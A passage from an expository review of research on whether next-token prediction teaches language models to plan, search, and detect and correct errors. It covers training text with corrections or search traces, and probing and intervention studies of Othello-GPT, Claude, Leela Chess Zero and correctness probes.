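More than one cause can apply to the same model. Forcing a wrong first node to see whether the model follows that arm also helps, as does training the model on the first choice alone. If the model trained only on the first choice also fails, teacher forcing did not make that token hard to learn, although it may still have removed the help that later tokens could give. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) offers another control, a binary tree in which the previous node on the path does not reveal the next.

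### Large pretrained models

The small-model results partly carry over to larger models. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to give only the first choice, without written reasoning, and used arms of one length at a time. They counted a model as able to handle a length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms, a much lower standard than solving the task reliably.

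| Model | Longest arms it could handle |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 nodes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with further training on the task | 3 nodes |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, with further training on the task | 5 nodes |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 nodes |

The small transformer's success on arms of three nodes qualifies the original result, because Bachmann and Nagarajan had only tested arms of four or more. Larger models handled graphs with many arms much better. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs with ten arms of three nodes, which the small transformer could not learn at all. But the larger models could not handle much longer arms.

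Some models did better on long arms when they were trained on shorter ones. The models Xu and colleagues could train still only guessed after training on arms of six, seven or eight nodes, but some trained on shorter arms did better than guessing on arms of up to eight. Xu and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier studies. In their account, the models of Saparov and colleagues saw both easy and hard problems, so they could extend a method they had already learned, while models trained on a single length had to discover the whole method at once.

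GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are not base models, so their successes are weak evidence about what next-token prediction alone can teach. Xu and colleagues also could not train GPT-5.4 on the task, and more training data might raise the limits for the other closed models. Path-star graphs contain unusually few clues. Programmers and mathematicians often get hints from names, familiar patterns or intermediate results, and a language model may be able to use these instead of a long hidden search.

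Writing out the search removed the limit in these tests. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backwards from the goal before answering. After 20 training updates, the models solved graphs that required 20 steps of look-ahead.

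## Choosing training text that shows changes and their results

In the path-finding experiments, the choice of training examples often decided whether a model learned to look ahead. The same is probably true for learning to judge changes. Next-token prediction can teach a model what a change does only if the training text shows the candidate solution and the change, followed by a token that depends on the change's effect. Some kinds of text meet these conditions much better than others, as the example of the faulty Python function for adding up prices shows.

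| Kind of text | What it might contain | What a model must work out to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | `range(len(prices))` | Which loop is right, with no information about wrong ones |
| Error followed by a correction | `range(len(prices) - 1)`, then "no", then `range(len(prices))` | That the loop just written is wrong, and what should replace it |
| Written-out search | Starting at 1 gives 9, undo; the full range gives 12, keep | What each attempt returns, and what to try next |
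| Action with the resulting state | "Start at 1. On 3, 4, 5 the function now returns 9." | The effect of one change, whether good or bad |

Newman complained that most published text is of the first kind. Researchers have therefore written programs that produce the other kinds in bulk, and compared models trained on them.

### Errors followed by immediate corrections

People usually delete the mistakes they notice while writing an article, so readers rarely see an error followed immediately by its correction. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding corrected errors like these to the training text helps. They used school-style maths problems, written by a program, that state how some quantities depend on others. For example, the number of film studios at a school might equal the number of daypacks in a dance studio plus the number of messenger bags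 in a film studio. The solution works out one quantity per sentence. The arithmetic drops multiples of 23 to keep the numbers small, so 17 + 13 = 7. Nearly all the remaining mistakes happen when the model starts on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

The program stores the dependencies, so it can insert this kind of mistake deliberately. Before each step, with a fixed probability, it names a quantity that can't be computed yet and adds a marker meaning "go back". It repeats this random choice after each false start, so at a probability of 50% the solution contains on average one false start for every correct step. Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on this text with ordinary next-token prediction, then tested them on problems longer than any in training. The models in the middle column were trained on problems with at most 15 operations, and those in the last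 column on problems with at most 21.

| Chance of an inserted error | Accuracy at 23 operations | Accuracy at 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| 40% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Every model trained on the same number of tokens. Because false starts use up tokens, the models with the most errors in their training text trained on the fewest problems, but they still did best.

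When the error rate in the training solutions was 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 50%, they went back two to four times on the hardest problems. Ye and colleagues suggest a reason why training on so many errors didn't lead the models to make a lot of them. If two correct steps and eight wrong ones are available at some point, and half the training solutions continue with an error, each correct step has a probability of 25% and each wrong one only 6.25%. A model that favors the most probable continuation therefore still writes a correct step.

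This explanation depends on the errors being scattered, which they were because the program picked them at random. People often make the same errors as each other. If half of all writers made the same tempting mistake, such as answering ten cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle, that mistake would be more probable than either correct step. A model trained on such text would make the mistake much more often, though it might still learn to correct it afterwards.

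Real errors with reliable corrections are hard to collect outside a synthetic setting, so Ye and colleagues tried a substitute that is easier to produce. They took a later step of a correct solution, inserted its opening words too early, and followed them with the "go back" marker. Accuracy at 23 operations rose from 78% to 88% with these fake errors at a rate of 10%, but fell to 55% at a rate of 50%. Many of the fake errors are steps that the solver could have taken at that point, so the text often marks a good step as a mistake. That is probably why the high rate lowered accuracy so much, even though real errors at the same rate gave the best result of all.

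### What a model trained on correct text registers

A model trained only on correct solutions has some information about its own mistakes. Ye and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state. Right after the solution names a quantity, the probe predicts whether the earlier steps have supplied everything needed to compute it. The probe was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities, but it recognised only about 60% of the cases where the model itself had chosen a quantity wrongly. A solver most needs to catch these cases, but they are too rare to affect the overall figure much.

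The model may detect a mistake only after making it because it has to consider every candidate before it names a quantity, but can then concentrate on the one it named.

Ye and colleagues tested how useful this information is. Whenever the probe indicated a mistake, a program deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. The figures below are for the same 23-operation problems as in the table above.

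| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions, no retries | 78% |
| Same model, retries when the probe reports a mistake | 79–80% |
| Same model, retries guided by a perfect detector | 88% |
| Same model, perfect detector and up to 50 retries | 90% |
| Trained with a 50% chance of inserted errors | 94.5% |

Even a perfect detector helped the model less than training on text with errors and corrections did. Rejecting a bad step only helps if the model then proposes a better one, and a model that was wrong once often assigns little probability to the right alternative. The probe also needed its own labelled examples, which came from the program that wrote the problems. Its success shows that the information is present in the network, but doesn't show that the network was using it.

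Correction was much harder to add later than detection. Ye and colleagues took the model trained on correct solutions and trained it further on text with errors, using LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Accuracy ended between 59% and 78%, so it never improved. Training all the weights, on as much text as the original training had used, raised it to 89%. They conclude that developers should include this kind of text in the main training run. But their evidence comes from small models and one kind of problem, and the training data of a large model trained on the web already includes many forum threads in which people correct themselves.

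### Search written out as text

Errors in the maths problems lasted for a few words. In a harder problem, a solver may have to follow a wrong line for some time before giving it up, and Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on text that records this. Their task is Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18, a finished answer is

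74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18.

A record of a search for the same target looks like this, in shortened form:

```
goal 18, numbers 74 24 36 44
try 74 - 44 = 30     left: 24 36 30
try 44 - 36 = 8      left: 74 24 8
   (three more tries)
go to 24 36 30
try 36 - 24 = 12     left: 30 12
   (24 more tries, from this position and the other four)
go to 30 12
try 30 - 12 = 18     goal reached
```

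The record lists each operation with its result, each return to an earlier position and each comparison with the goal. It omits the scores that the search program used to decide where to go next, but the order of the positions reflects them. After the first five tries, the program visits, in turn, positions whose numbers add up to 72, 88, 88, 112 and 112 more than the target. To predict the next position, a model has to learn something like this score. Training on this record therefore rewards a model for evaluating positions, but by the program's rough rule rather than by their true chance of success.

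Gandhi and colleagues generated records of 500,000 searches with 12 simple search methods. Only 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained one model with 250 million parameters on these records and another on the shortest correct solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches found a solution 51.27% of the time, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions. The model trained on searches did the arithmetic itself, making about two errors per search on average.

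The comparison favors the search model because a search counts as a success if a correct solution appears anywhere in it. One long record can contain dozens of attempts, while the solution-trained model makes only one. Giving that model several attempts, each checked against the target, might have closed part of the gap. The search model also did slightly worse than the average of the programs it learned from. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised its accuracy by about five or six percentage points. The improved versions solved about 36% of a set of problems on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the 12 methods could solve.

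Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, published similar work at about the same time but wrote the scores into the text. They used A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. For each position, A-star adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the cost still to come, and it always explores the position with the lowest total. This is their record for a maze of nine squares:

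```
create 0 2 c0 c3
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0
close  1 0 c3 c0
plan   0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0
```

The first two numbers on each line are the coordinates of a square. The next two are the number of steps taken to reach it and the estimated number left to the goal. In the third line, for example, these are one and two. "Create" adds a square to the list of those to explore, and "close" marks it as explored.

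When training examples were scarce, models trained on these search records found the best route through a maze far more often than models trained on routes alone. With 100,000 examples or fewer, even the smallest search-trained model, with 15 million parameters, beat a much larger model trained on routes. With enough examples, the route-trained models caught up with the weakest search-trained model. For more than 90% of test mazes, the search-trained models reproduced records of thousands of tokens without an error. Getting 90% of 2,000-token records entirely right requires an error rate of about one token in 19,000, much lower than the 1% usually assumed in the argument that errors snowball.

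The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These are the results on 200 test puzzles:

| Training text | Parameters | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search and solution | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Solutions only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
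| Search and solution | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

At 175 million parameters, the search record helped the model find the shortest solution but didn't help it solve more puzzles. Lehnert and colleagues then had the smallest search-trained model write 32 searches for each training puzzle, kept the shortest search that reached an optimal solution, and trained the model on those searches. After three rounds, the model, which they named Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the test puzzles in the fewest moves, with searches 26.8% shorter on average than A-star's. Each round used next-token prediction, and the new information came from selecting which searches to train on, as in the earlier calculation about predicting only successful attempts.

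Length is the main obstacle to using this kind of text on harder problems. A search for five Countdown numbers instead of four can run to 60,000 tokens, and Lehnert and colleagues warn that their records may grow exponentially with the length of the solution. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that a model has a fixed context length, so Gandhi and colleagues had to use shorter searches that succeed less often. The small models of Saparov and colleagues still had trouble with larger graphs when allowed to write out their search steps. In all these experiments, the researchers already had a program that could search the problem and write the training text. Such a program may not exist for a new proof or a large piece of software.

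### Learning preconditions and effects from sequences of actions

A model that has learned what each action does might not need examples of search in its training text, since a separate program could do the searching. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested whether a transformer can learn what actions do from their names alone. STRIPS, a classic notation for planning problems, describes each action by its preconditions (facts that must be true beforehand) and its effects (facts that the action makes true or false). To stack block A on block B, for example, a robot hand must be holding A and nothing may be on top of B. Afterwards, A is on B, the hand is empty, and B is covered.

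The following sequence shows what there is to learn:

| | Action | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up A | yes |
| 2 | Stack A on B | yes |
| 3 | Pick up C | yes |
| 4 | Stack A on B | no |

The fourth action is impossible because the hand let go of A at step 2. Nothing in the sequence mentions the hand or what it holds. To predict the last column, a model has to keep track of such facts, and for each one it needs the most recent action that changed it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues therefore used a form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) that favors recent matches. It gives each earlier position *j* the weight

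score of *j* × Π (1 − score of *k*), multiplying over every position *k* between *j* and the present one.

If actions 1 and 2 each score 1 for the fact "the hand holds A" and action 3 scores 0, then action 2 gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.

The training data had 100,000 sequences from each of five domains, including stacked blocks, sliding tiles and parcel delivery. Most of these sequences had up to 50 actions, and the test sequences were up to four times as long. In the larger maze domain, the limits were 200 actions for training and 400 for testing. A sequence counted as correct only if the model classified every action in it correctly. On the larger version of each domain, the model with the modified attention got between 96% and 99.9% of the test sequences right. Two standard transformers were nearly perfect on the training sequences but got only 24% to 58% of the longer ones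 right.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted explicit rules from the networks. They queried a network about every fact at each point in the training sequences. They listed a fact as a precondition of an action if it was true at least 95% of the time before that action occurred, and they took the most common change as the action's effect. An ordinary planning program used these rules to solve between 98% and 100% of new problems. This also worked with the standard transformers, as long as they extracted the rules from short sequences.

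So a network can learn preconditions and effects by predicting actions, but the training sequences contained two kinds of help that ordinary text mostly lacks. First, about half of the training actions were impossible and labelled as such. A model trained only on what people did cannot easily tell an impossible action from one that people rarely choose. Second, the sequences began with a description of the starting state and ended with special actions, each possible only if a particular fact was true. Without these final actions, the network with modified attention could still tell possible sequences from impossible ones, but the researchers could not have obtained rules from it.

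The questions about the final state also improved the network. In one experiment with eight blocks and 100 possible starting states, they raised its accuracy on long sequences from 87% to 98.5%, although it had more to predict. So even a little text about the state after a series of actions can help a model learn what the actions do.

### Seeing a change and making it

Those sequences were random walks, so nothing hidden influenced which actions appeared in them. But people choose their changes for reasons, which can make a helpful change look harmful. Suppose 100 files of code are fragile and 100 are robust, and programmers add a safety check mostly where they expect trouble.

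| | Files | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile, with the check | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Fragile, without the check | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Robust, with the check | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Robust, without the check | 80 | 8 (10%) |

The check reduces failures in both kinds of file. Yet 33 of the 100 files with the check fail, compared with 18 of the 100 without it. A model whose only input is whether a file has the check gets the lowest loss by predicting a 33% chance of failure with it and 18% without it. These predictions are correct for files that other people wrote, but misleading about what the check does. Adding it to the 100 files that lack it would lower the overall failure rate from 25.5% to 22.5%. A solver that relied on these predictions would instead remove it from the other 100, which would raise the rate to 30%.

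The confusion goes away if the model's input includes everything that makes a file fragile. Given the full program and its specification, the model should predict a 50% chance of failure for a fragile file without the check and 40% with it, so comparing the two predictions gives the check's true effect. Programming is a favorable case because a program's result on a given input usually follows from its code. The model must still use this information, and a small model might instead learn to associate checks with failure because that takes less capacity.

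The confusion remains if the text doesn't show its cause. The fragile files might be the ones that depend on an unreliable server, which nothing in the code reveals. A partial clue may not be enough either. Suppose a comment in each file marks it as fragile or robust and is right 90% of the time. The check still looks harmful in both groups. Among files marked fragile, 39% of those with the check fail, compared with 38% of those without it. Among files marked robust, the figures are 16% and 11%.

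Records of the same file before and after a change are much better evidence. If the programmers' 100 files had a failure rate of 42% before they added the check and 33% afterwards, the text shows a drop of nine percentage points. This comparison can still be misleading if something else changed at the same time, such as a repair to the server. Making changes at random removes the link between a change and the reasons for it, and a computer can make random changes to large amounts of code.

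### When the model's own words are the action

*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem that arises when a predictor starts to act. If the people who wrote its training text had more information than it has, the model can treat its own guesses as evidence. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in a program's parser or in its database code. The engineers who wrote the training text named the right part 95% of the time because they had seen an error log, which the text leaves out. A model without the log can only guess. But once it has written "the fault is in the parser", the best prediction of how such a text continues is based on a 95% chance that the parser is at fault, even though the real chance is still 50%.

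The mistake affects how the model uses later evidence. Suppose a test fails a faulty parser 80% of the time and always passes a sound one, and this parser passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the parser is at fault should fall from 50% to 0.10/0.60, or 17%. If the model starts at 95%, its estimate falls only to 0.19/0.24, or 79%, so it would keep looking in the parser.

Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions. Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model learns from what happens after an action but not from having chosen it. They show that supervised training can teach this if a teacher supplies the correct action for the situations the model's own choices lead to. Ordinary text cannot provide these corrections because its writers finished before the model made any choices. Delusions also disappear if the model has all the information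 the writer had.

A model can still learn from text how to discover causes, even though these arguments limit what it can conclude about particular ones. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert who first experimented and then used the results to reach a goal. Similarly, a person might try several switches to find the one that turns on a lamp, then use it. A model that learns this routine can operate a lamp even if its working switch never worked in any training example. In the paper's tests, the agents discovered and used causal links that were absent from their training data. Language models could also apply such strategies to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations in the prompt.

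This is a strong reply to the claim that passive text can teach only correlations, but it works only if the model can experiment when it is used. In the example of the files, a model that has learned the routine could add the check, run the tests on both versions and keep the better one. A model that only writes text can write "I ran the tests and they passed", but that result is another prediction. If a hidden cause has made the model wrong about the check's effect, its imagined experiment will contain the same mistake.

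## Looking inside a trained model for look-ahead and error detection

Researchers cannot tell from a model's text alone whether the model computed what a change would do, so some examine the network itself. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, and the model's output depends on them.

### Probes and interventions

A probe, the kind of classifier that Ye and colleagues used, predicts some property from a network's activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If it is accurate on new examples, the activations contain that information. Researchers often also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, to check that the accuracy doesn't come entirely from the probe's own training.

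In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it runs and observe the effect on its output. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a pattern of activations that represents a concept.

Only an intervention can show that the model uses the quantity, because a probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found an example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the model began the sentence, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had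 led to a different animal. All the models they tested switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a network may store the same information in several places. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that this could explain part of their result.

### Othello-GPT and its internal board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in game records. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

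On new games, the model's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Predicting legal moves requires keeping track of which discs have changed colour. The best probe misread the state of only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network had random weights. Li and colleagues then edited this internal board. The following row shows what such an edit should do:

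| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Can black play on square 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | black | white | empty | yes, trapping the white disc |
| After the edit | black | black | empty | no, unless another line allows it |

The researchers adjusted the model's activations in each of 1,000 positions until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors against the same altered boards. The method worked even on boards that legal play could never produce, where the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

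Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the internal board. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a probe can read this with up to 99.6% accuracy. Adding one pattern to the activations is enough to change a disc's owner on the internal board. The network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. Removing this information for one disc changed the predicted moves to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the predictions had 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 without the intervention.

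So a network trained only on prediction can compute how a move changes the board and use the result, but this doesn't show that it can compute how the move changes the chance of winning. Predicting moves in random games doesn't require representing which moves are good. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its predictions depended on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal. They interpret this as a sign of strategy, though it doesn't show that the model compares the results of different moves.

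The internal board does not fully explain even how the model finds legal moves. Late in a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven kinds of language model learned the internal board, with accuracies of up to 99%, so it does not depend on one design.

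### Preparing for later tokens in ordinary text

Probes can predict, to some extent, words that a language model will write several tokens later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations. The first, pre-caching, is that the model computes something to help with a later token even though it doesn't help with the next one. The second, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that whatever helps with the next token also happens to be useful later, as when a model works out the topic of a sentence.

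Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because predictions at later positions use activations from earlier ones. When the model predicts a later token badly, training also adjusts the computations at those earlier positions. Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment, so that each position was trained only to predict its own next token. They measured pre-caching by how much worse this "myopic" model performed than an ordinarily trained one.

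The first test was an artificial task in which the network had to apply a complicated function to each of the last ten inputs and add up the outputs. It could do this only by computing the function as each input arrived and storing the output. The ordinary network's error was 0.0074, while the myopic network's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later positions when a task requires it.

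On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. These are the losses of models with the design of GPT-2 and 124 million parameters, which Wu and colleagues trained from scratch:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model still got 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. In the Pythia family, which has up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size, though this comparison is less direct because the models had ordinary training before the experiment. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In Google's Gemma 2, the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to predicting future tokens than features that directly helped predict the next token.

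The small gap suggests that most text needs little preparation, but an average loss can hide look-ahead that matters only occasionally, so the gap does not show how much a model prepares when it solves a hard problem. The amount also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that networks trained on an artificial grammar mostly held information about the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths held a lot about tokens much further ahead, even with next-token training. These findings are correlations and do not come from an intervention.

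### Planning a word before writing it

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). Backward planning is more relevant to problem solving, where the right first step can depend on a later one, as in the path-star task.

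A simple test of look-ahead is to have a model complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", the model has to account for a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on instructions after text prediction. The two smallest always predicted "a", while the largest predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

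The models' activations contained features (patterns that each stand for one concept) that represented "accountant" before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely. The features had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is so common that the models predict it anyway.

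The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. In a task about dogs leaving a group, they wrote "there are 1 dog". They produced the right number when they reached it, but did not use it to choose between "is" and "are" beforehand.

Longer plans were rarer. The largest of these models completed a rhyming couplet correctly about 60% of the time. When the features for a different rhyme were strengthened at the end of the first line, the model produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did, so the model was planning the rhyme in advance but not clearly choosing the earlier words to fit it.

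Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes can be misleading when used to study how models write rhyming couplets. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared up to 63% of the time, though the test used only five pairs of prompts and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across them. In the other two models, the replacement had almost no effect, because they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyming word.

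Larger models usually show more planning, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows that size isn't the only factor. *What's the plan?* (2026) used other measures and found some planning, though weaker, even in the smallest models it tested. Steering could change these models' rhymes and their answers to questions.

The clearest case of backward planning comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

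Lindsey and colleagues also added features for words that the model had not planned. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding the feature for "green" changed the next line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their feature-tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are not typical.

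Deployed models like Claude are trained further after text prediction, so the result in Claude does not show that text prediction alone teaches a model to plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this further training could matter. With teacher forcing, a model that fails to predict "an" because it hasn't planned the next word still receives the correct article before predicting that word. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, which may train it more strongly to plan.

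### Look-ahead in a chess network

The most detailed evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a network that learned from chess positions instead of text. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version trained to match the results of a tree search that used an earlier network, so its training data already contained the results of comparing many possible moves. Leela normally runs with an external search program, but Jenner and colleagues removed it and had the network choose a move in a single pass.

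The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks bad unless the network accounts for the rook move that follows.

Leela has a separate set of activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Replacing the destination of the player's second move, h4 in this puzzle, reduced the log odds of the correct *first* move by an average of 1.88. Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that Leela chooses a move divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this drop would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the square where the boards differed, the most influential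 square in each puzzle caused an average drop of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

The network also has a connection that carries information from the destination of the second move back to that of the first. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Another experiment stopped the network from computing what the piece could do after its second move, but left the move itself intact. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe could identify the second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the probe was used on a network with random weights.

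These interventions show that the consequences of a later move affect the present choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several possible lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers several, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the experiments on another set of puzzles and argues that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead.

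### Probes that predict correctness

For problem solving, the most useful internal signal would show whether the current solution is right. Ye and colleagues found such a signal in small models trained on error-free solutions, and later studies have looked for it in larger ones. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) divides each chain of thought into sections that end in an intermediate answer. Before R1-Distill-Llama-8B had finished writing an intermediate answer to a maths problem, a probe could predict whether that answer would be right. This model was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so the signal may come from that training.

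The strength of the signal varies by subject. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier probes applied straight after a question did better than chance at predicting success on trivia, but that success on mathematical reasoning was harder to predict. A probe that works on one kind of problem therefore needs to be tested on another before anyone relies on it there.

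Published accuracies can also mislead, because a probe can score well across many questions just by detecting which ones are hard, as Bulut's difficulty score did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this problem. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to a prediction based on the question's difficulty and other simple clues. But they could still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which is closer to what a solver needs.

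A solver also needs to know which step caused the failure. If researchers label every step of a failed attempt "wrong", good steps get the same label as bad ones, and the probe learns to recognise attempts that fail. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* therefore compares these labels with two others, one giving the share of continuations that succeed from each point and one marking the failing step. If a probe trained on the share of successful continuations is accurate, it can estimate the chance of success without generating any continuations.

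*What Am I Missing?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a single step. A model working on a problem could ask a teacher model a question. The best predictor of final success used the activations from before and after the model wrote its question, and it worked even before the teacher replied. The change in activations is therefore informative, though it might reflect a model that was already close to the answer and so asked a better question.

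These results don't show that the model acts on the signal. *Temporal Predictors* describes earlier work in which a model's activations ranked the correct fact highest, yet the model repeatedly failed to output it. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, an outside program had to act on the signal. A direct test would change the signal from "right" to "wrong" during a sound chain of thought and count how often the model rechecks its work. A change in that count would show that the model uses the signal, regardless of the verdict it would output if asked.

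### Telling internal search from a direct mapping

A network can also choose well without any search. It might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually calls for a knight sacrifice, and go directly from the arrangement to the move. Good results on new positions do not rule this out, because a learned rule can apply to positions that were not in the training data. Evidence of internal search would have to show that:

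- the network represents at least two options before it chooses;
- it represents the consequences of each option, and changing those consequences changes how likely it is to choose the option;
- it compares the options, so that making the best one's consequences worse leads it to choose the next best.

The main findings meet different parts of this standard:

| Network | Several options | Consequences affect the choice | Comparison of consequences |
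|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | not shown | only for moves already made | not shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | yes | not shown | not shown |
| Leela, chess | some evidence | yes, along one line of play | not shown |

Claude's switch from "rabbit" to "habit" looks like a comparison, but the intervention suppressed the word "rabbit", not a prediction of how the finished line would read. Claude may have chosen between the two words only by sound and association. Leela comes closest to the full standard, but it learned from the results of a search. Among networks trained only to predict the next item, the best candidates are the small graph models of Saparov and colleagues, because their layers appear to follow many routes at once. However, their training examples were designed to teach this.

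Researchers could apply the same standard to a base model choosing between two repairs to the price-adding function. They would first train a probe on other programs to detect whether a loop reaches the last item in a list. They would then reverse that signal in the model for each repair, leaving the text unchanged. If the model switched to the repair whose loop now appeared to reach the last item, its choice would depend on a predicted effect. If it kept its original choice, it might be relying on how familiar each line looks, or on information about the effect that the probe had missed.

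## Having a language model judge solutions and steps

A solver can use a model's judgement without examining its activations if the model's output expresses that judgement. The solver can compare the probabilities the model gives to different answers, or ask the model whether an answer is right. A third method, training a model on solutions already marked right or wrong, needs the most preparation.

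### Comparing probabilities

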